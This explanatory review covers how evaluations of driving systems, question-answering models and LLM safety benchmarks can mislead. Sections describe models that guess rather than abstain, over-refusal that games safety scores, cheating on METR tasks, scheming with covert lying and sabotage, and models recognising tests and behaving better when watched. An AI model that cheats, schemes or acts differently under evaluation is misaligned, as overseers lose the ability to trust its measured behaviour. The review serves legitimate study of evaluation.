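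To check how much their generated images affected planning scores, Cao and colleagues gave generated copies of the original views to a planner trained only on real images. Its recognition of roads and vehicles got clearly worse, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When the views came from points off the human driver's path, the score dropped to 44.2, while recognition barely changed. Most of the drop therefore came from being off the path, which is what the test is meant to measure. This is good evidence, but it comes from one planner and does not cover the behaviour of other drivers.

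*NAVSIM* reports that its score tracked closed-loop results about equally well whether traffic was replayed or reacted to the car. Both versions could still make the same mistakes about real drivers. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines generated views with traffic movements recorded on real roads, so the movements are realistic but the other cars don't react to the car under test. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one in which traffic reacts, because the two kinds of test have different weaknesses.

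However, agreement between two simulated tests is not evidence of how a system drives on real roads. Cao and colleagues state that they do not claim any correlation with the performance of real vehicles.

### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Evidence about how driving systems perform on the road comes from counting crashes. Researchers divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in similar places. Most published comparisons concern Waymo, whose driverless taxis had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, according to company figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

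*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the main results. Over 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. A later study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split it into eleven types of crash, which can reveal an increase in one type that an overall average would hide. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

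A common objection is that crashes are counted differently for driverless cars and human drivers. Companies have to report crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, while many minor crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. If the police record 2 human crashes per million miles and a company reports 1.5, its cars appear to crash 25% less often. If the police miss half of all human crashes, the true human rate is 4, and the company's cars crash 62.5% less often. The result therefore depends heavily on researchers' estimate of how many human crashes go unreported.

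Comparisons based on insurance claims don't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent models with modern driver assistance, which answers the complaint that many human drivers are in old cars.

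A comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers are chosen. Waymo argued in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) against comparing its system only with drivers at their worst, and said it was looking for a benchmark that reflects a safe driver. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can crash less often than average and still be worse than a careful driver.

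Waymo's results also don't carry over to other companies. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human benchmark, but Cruise, a rival service, had a much higher one. The comparison covered only about a million Waymo miles and three quarters of a million Cruise miles.

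The evidence is weakest for the most severe crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes are much more frequent, so their rates can be compared over fewer miles. A large reduction in insurance claims is mostly a reduction in minor crashes, so it would barely change if a rare fault caused a few additional deaths.

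## Question answering where guessing raises the score

Unlike an image restorer, a language model that answers questions can say "I don't know". Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so this response counts the same as a wrong answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this way of scoring helps to explain why chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence. They published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

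### Why a guess never lowers the score

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, answering scores $p$ on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the answer has any chance of being right. If a model guesses the birthdays of 3,650 people it knows nothing about, it will get about 10 right and state about 3,640 false dates. It will still score higher than a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

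Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any real credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how guessing can affect a comparison between models. It gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

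| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it answered, and o4-mini on 24%. Subtracting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

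For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini, which got 16.0% right, and o4-mini, which got 20.6%. When they told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% and o4-mini got 20.2%. The older model, o4-mini, had led only because it guessed more often.

### Errors that come from pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues make a separate argument, which does not involve benchmark scoring, that this stage produces false statements even if the text contains none.

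The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels statements as valid or false. Half of the test statements come from the training text and are valid, and half are random false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. The result is

$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

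where err is the probability that the language model generates a false statement, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration: how far the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements differs from their share of the training text. The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

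1. If it accepts a false statement, that statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. The language model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much.
2. If it rejects a valid statement, the language model has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model still has to give the rejected statements, as a group, their proper total. The few valid ones among them can hold little of it, so most goes to false statements.

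A classifier can learn spelling because it follows patterns, so the bound is low. Birthdays are arbitrary, so no classifier can learn to judge one that the training text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals many times.

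Some fabrications can't be explained by a fact appearing only once in the training text. Most publications probably appear there repeatedly, because authors publicise their work, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store such facts poorly.

The bound applies to calibrated models that have only been pretrained. A model that always says "I don't know" predicts text badly but makes no false statements, so OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. Later training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The guessing argument is meant to explain why later training has only partly done this.

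### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$, the charge is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure would earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

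OpenAI acknowledges that some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add a call to state the penalty in the question itself and to change the main benchmarks this way, instead of adding specialised ones that leaderboards ignore. They want the penalty stated because the harm an error does depends on the use. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

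The effect was tested on SimpleQA with four models and a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, and if the answers are inconsistent, the system says "I don't know". Each cell shows the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | No charge, rule unstated | Charge of 1, rule unstated | No charge, rule stated | Charge of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
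| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's score on plain accuracy but raised it when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1, whether or not the question stated the scoring rule, so the penalty explains most of the change. The third column is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team used a different safeguard there. When the question told the model to guess, the system picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

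### Rankings on benchmarks that charge for errors

The best-known benchmark of this kind is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. It penalises wrong answers more than abstentions, and the paper cites the guessing argument as a reason. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

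On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader for each of its three measures:

- **Net score.** Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.
- **Accuracy.** Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68%.
- **Hallucination rate.** This is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

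If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Fable would then score higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about half a point. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. The choice between them depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, which accuracy doesn't reflect because it gives wrong answers no penalty.

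Penalizing errors also changed how models ranked when the index launched in 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that larger models tended to know more, but that Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it had a lower hallucination rate.

### Whether scoring causes the guessing

OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argues that developers choose training methods and models by their scores, so methods that reduce errors but also lower accuracy are passed over. Kalai and colleagues show that developers quote accuracy benchmarks in their model reports, but not that anyone rejected a more cautious model because of its scores. OpenAI itself released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it had a lower SimpleQA accuracy than its predecessor, so developers can resist the pressure to maximize accuracy.

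Training experiments provide more direct evidence because they use the score as the reward that changes the model. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on questions that people had typed into Google.

| Training | Llama: right | No answer | Wrong | Qwen: right | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
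| Imitating correct answers | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 30.1% | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Reward of 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward of 1, 0 for no answer, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention in both models. For Qwen, which had abstained on a third of the questions, this raised the share of wrong answers from 44.5% to 63.0%. For Llama, which had rarely abstained, the share of wrong answers fell because training also helped it find more right answers. Training to imitate correct answers also eliminated abstention, without using any score. A reward for guessing is therefore sufficient to stop a model from abstaining, but not necessary.

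Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar loss with mathematics problems. After ordinary training with rewards, four models answered "I don't know" to at most 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, rewarding only "I don't know" on those and adding no penalty for wrong answers. The rate of "I don't know" answers rose to between 79% and 85% for three models, but only to 4% for the smallest. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell slightly, and by ten points at most.

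The summary of Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* goes further than OpenAI's page, claiming that penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys a model's calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) supports part of this. It reports that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse and that adding a Brier score, one of the proper scoring rules used for weather forecasts, improved it.

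However, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the overconfidence to other parts of later training. Huang and colleagues compared five pretrained models with their finished chatbot versions on about 22,000 factual questions, and measured confidence by the average probability of the words in an answer. The chatbots gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. At that level of confidence, 3% of the pretrained Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, compared with 26% of its chatbot version's. The researchers blame imitation of example answers and preference training (which teaches a model to favour one answer over another), neither of which has to involve a benchmark that scores answers as right or wrong.

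### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A stated threshold helps only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right and act on that judgment. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, the four models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

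Smaller models barely responded to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. An evaluator who saw only the 91% could mistake the effect of the wording for caution.

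Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be right and asked them whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Misjudging their own accuracy therefore can't be the whole problem. These were small models, and larger ones may follow the threshold better.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert its response into a probability, and withheld answers below the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this system answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while the models given the "I abstain" line answered only 7%. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and used it on a harder set at a threshold of 75%, the system scored worse than one that never answers.

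A benchmark can also ask a model to state its confidence, and some already measure how well that confidence is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration does not measure hallucination, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Scoring well by refusing too much

Whether a model can score well by refusing too much depends on the score. The hallucination rate is the easiest to exploit, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's rankings, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. On a net score, never answering earns 0, which beats only negative scores. With a penalty of 3, all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below zero without the safeguard, as did all 12 of Moon's main model versions when given the rule without the "I abstain"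 line. OLMo 2 32B, a larger model that Moon also tested, scored above zero.

Training on a net score can also make a model abstain too often. After training with the reward of 1, 0 and −1, Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions. Gao and colleagues explain that the training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions are reinforced, and the model can stop answering before it has learned which questions it can answer correctly.

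The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small model called Granite almost never abstained on medical questions when it lost half a point for abstaining, and always abstained when it gained 0.3 points. With the same 0.3-point reward, a Qwen model abstained on 41.0% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

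Rewarding abstention does not always make a model overcautious. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave abstentions the same reward as right answers, so always abstaining was in theory the best strategy. The model nevertheless abstained on only 55.2% of one question set and 27.5% of another, and lost less than 15% of its accuracy. According to the paper, the model kept the answers it was sure of because this let it earn the reward with the least change to its behaviour. Gao and colleagues rewarded abstention only when every sampled answer to a question was wrong. After training, their Llama model got 42.7% of questions right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 38.7% and 55.3% before.

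### What the charge leaves out

One objection to changing the benchmarks is that better models and web search will make wrong answers rare. Kalai and colleagues reply that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, and guessing on those still raises a model's expected accuracy score.

They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and no answer leaves no proper place for hedged ones. "Sometime in autumn" may be the most honest answer to a question about a birthday, but a grader who expects a date could mark it wrong.

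A uniform penalty also treats all wrong answers alike. In the earlier medicine example, the system's accuracy rose after an update that introduced ten answers with fatal doses. With a penalty of 3 points per error, its score on the 10,000 questions would also rise, from 9,600 to 9,760. A benchmark could set a higher penalty for questions about doses, but somebody would first have to decide how much worse those errors are, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

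## Safety benchmarks for language models

A language model should decline some requests that it could answer, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. Developers test this with safety benchmarks, whose scores appear in model reports and influence which models organisations buy and release. Whether the scores are evidence of safety depends on construct validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures the property its developers claim it measures.

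### How replies become a safety score

HarmBench, which came out in 2024, is a typical example. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, describe how HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, uses it:

1. The model receives 400 requests. About half ask directly for something harmful, a quarter place such a request inside a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text.
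2. Two other language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, act as judges and rate each reply on a five-point scale.
3. The software averages the two ratings for each reply, then averages over all the requests.
4. HELM Safety averages the result with those from four other benchmarks to get one overall score.

With the ratings $r_{j1}$ and $r_{j2}$ for request $j$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the HarmBench score is

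$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{r_{j1}+r_{j2}}{2}$$

Anyone who concludes from a high score that a model is safe assumes that a safe model is one that refuses the benchmark's requests, that the judges can tell a safe reply from a harmful one, and that a single average can represent all the replies.

### A list of requests in place of safety

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most cover a narrow range of dangers. In 170 of them (81%), the developers had fixed both the risks and the prompts in advance. Another 33 searched for new versions of known risks, and only two could reveal unforeseen risks. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

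They also found that 143 of the benchmarks (68%) use single-turn exchanges, in which the model sees one message and replies once. But someone who wants help with a crime can spread the request over a long conversation in which each message looks harmless. An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, may also do harm through a series of actions without writing anything objectionable.

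A model can also pass for reasons unrelated to good judgment. A program that never answers would get a perfect refusal score, just as it would get a hallucination rate of zero in question answering. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful tasks with several steps, a model that tries to do the task and fails counts as safe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran AgentHarm and three other agent benchmarks on up to 22 models. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, had the best AgentHarm score among the 18 models that completed three of the four benchmarks, perhaps partly because it was unable to complete the harmful tasks.

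Even a correct count of failures says little about harm. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of replies that pass. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. The requests also don't occur in the same proportions as in real use, so Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each failure rate by how common the request is:

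$$\text{calibrated frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}$$

Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests in a category that makes up one in 100 real messages, and on 20% in a category that makes up one in 100,000. Per million messages, it would give 200 harmful replies in the common category and two in the rare one, although its benchmark failure rate is ten times higher in the rare one. If the rare category is bioweapons, those two replies could still do more harm than the other 200.

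Yu and colleagues tried a similar calculation with a small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Despite the equal rates, the estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such advice, and nobody observed any actual harm.

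### How much depends on the judge

A language model used as a judge can misclassify a harmful reply as a refusal, or the reverse. Yu and colleagues point out that many benchmarks include a measure of how much their scores vary, but the ground truth for those scores is usually another automatic label. Repeating the test can show that a judge is consistent, but it doesn't show whether the judge's labels are correct.

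Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge affected benchmark scores. Scores from the old and new judges had a correlation of 0.98 on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, and 0.97 on a set of fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak secrets. On AgentHarm, agreement with refusal rates judged by Google's Gemini was only 0.69. Developers therefore have to check the judge separately for each benchmark, ideally against the judgments of people who know the subject.

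### One average for several behaviours

Stewart and colleagues examined whether HELM Safety's results on harmful requests reflect a single tendency to refuse. Four of the leaderboard's five benchmarks bear on this tendency, but three of them had average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still separated the models well enough to analyse. Benchmarks on which almost every model scores near the maximum are called saturated, and they are common. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

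Two models can get the same HarmBench score by refusing different kinds of requests. One might refuse all 100 copyright requests but only 200 of the 300 others, while another might refuse all 300 others but reproduce every copyrighted text. Both would score 75%, but a user worried about dangerous instructions should prefer the second model.

To find out whether real results look like this, Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form here, the probability that model $i$ passes request $j$ is

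$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's general ability to refuse, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the request, and $a_j$ is how sharply the request separates strong models from weak ones. If HarmBench measures one tendency, a single $\theta$ for each model should predict its results about as well as several would.

The team used results from 81 models on 398 requests, counting a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it the top rating. They fitted the formula to 80% of the results and predicted the rest. Their best version with one ability assigned an average probability of 72% to the actual outcomes (a geometric mean, calculated from the published log-loss). Using separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a scenario and copyright requests raised this to 77%.

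Much of the difference seems to come from the copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues explain that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with recognising danger. Without those requests, a model with one ability reached 75% and a model with two reached 76%. The second ability still helped in every repetition, but a HarmBench average that excluded copyright would come much closer to measuring one thing.

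The mixture can also distort comparisons between companies. Among models with the same overall ability to refuse, OpenAI's and Anthropic's had clearly different pass rates on 13 requests. When the team matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one such difference remained. This evidence is weaker because the separate matching can hide real differences between the companies, and the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. The results are for HELM Safety's version of HarmBench, which uses different judges from the original.

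### Whether benchmarks for the same concept agree

Two good tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order if their designers define it the same way, but designers often define it differently. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is common for ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity.

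Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A model with a true pass rate of 67% would score between about 62% and 72% on 19 out of 20 random samples of 400 requests, so a lead of two or three points on a benchmark of that size may be due to chance.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report the broadest direct test of agreement between benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four with formatting problems, then compared how each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models.

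Scores on benchmarks for the same capability were mostly correlated. For benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may cover several unrelated behaviours. But a buyer can't assume that a model that scores well on one bias benchmark will do well on another.

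BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to measure reasoning ability more than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

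The scoring method also affects how benchmarks rank models. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using a language model as judge predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. Some of the agreement between safety benchmarks may therefore come from using language models as judges.

The clearest pattern was that models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tended to have worse scores for over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous. A refusal score could therefore rise because a model refuses more requests in general, and an over-refusal test is needed to rule this out.

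Benchmarks for agents disagree too, as these results from Wang and colleagues show. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Recognises harmless actions (R-Judge) | Ignores planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Does not complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
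| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

These three benchmarks test different behaviours, so it is unsurprising that their scores disagree, and this does not make any of them invalid. The disagreement matters when a developer chooses a model using whichever safety score is available. Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. They found an apparent tradeoff between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

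### Safetywashing and later tests of it

A safety score can also rise simply because models are becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that name for presenting general progress as progress in safety. To measure the risk, they

1. collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks,
2. combined these into one capability score, using the weighted sum along which the models differed most, and
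3. calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

| Benchmark | What a good score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite a jailbreak | −0.31 |
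| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with model capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could improve these scores by training a bigger model, without any safety work. The negative correlations on other benchmarks are just as important, because they mean that larger models in 2024 were more likely to flatter users and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

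The same study found that the Brier score, the proper scoring rule used for weather forecasts, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score rewards both accuracy and calibration, so a developer who uses it to compare the calibration of different models will mostly be comparing their accuracy.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers by mistake, and patients benefit whatever the cause. The objection is to presenting the improvement as the result of safety research or as evidence about other risks.

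Later tests give mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests. Among their original 21 models, the more capable ones more often chose blackmail or leaks in the fictional scenarios (the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44). Among 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 among 21 models to 0.34 among 41. Both changes could be due to chance.

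Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The 2024 warning therefore still applies to some benchmarks, but safety scores do not always rise with capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks publish the correlation with capability, which would let readers check each case.

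### When the scoring rule decides the result

In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, 52.7%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which recognised 97% of the harmless records, scored only 0.70. If the score were instead the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe ones, the program that always answers "unsafe"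 would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

Cheating creates a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

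How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of a certain length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Under the strictest rule, the time horizon is shorter than these tasks, and under the other two it is longer. The strictest rule is sensible for estimating what the model can do honestly, but it makes a model that cheats look less capable and so less dangerous. Reporting the cheating rate alongside the time horizon would avoid this.

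### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. If the model then behaves more safely than it would in ordinary use, its score overstates its safety.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, tried to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers do not want. They taught the models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Across a range of tests, covert actions such as lying or sabotage fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates these results. In an experimental training run, the measured rate of such recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%.

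How much could this matter? Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate $r$ when it doesn't. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$m=(1-a)\,r$$

An increase in $a$ from 2% to 20.6%, as in the experimental run, would lower the measured rate by 19% even if the model's behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same. That would account for only a small part of the drop from 13% to 0.4%. To explain the whole drop, o3 would have had to go from recognising none of the tests to recognising about 97% of them. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning.

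Testers now study evaluation awareness as a separate subject. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists it among the subjects of a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark, along with sabotage, covert actions and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In July 2026 Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Like the FDA's comparison of new scanner software with older products, this result does not show how risky the baseline is. It also gives little reassurance if the new model is better at recognising tests.

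### What the tests are good for

Many of these objections matter less when a developer compares two versions of the same model. If the requests and the judge stay the same, and refusals of requests about chemical weapons fall from 98% to 80% after an update, something has probably gone wrong. The developer can investigate without settling what the whole benchmark measures. The test takes little enough effort to run on every new version, though it can only catch regressions in behaviour that the requests cover.

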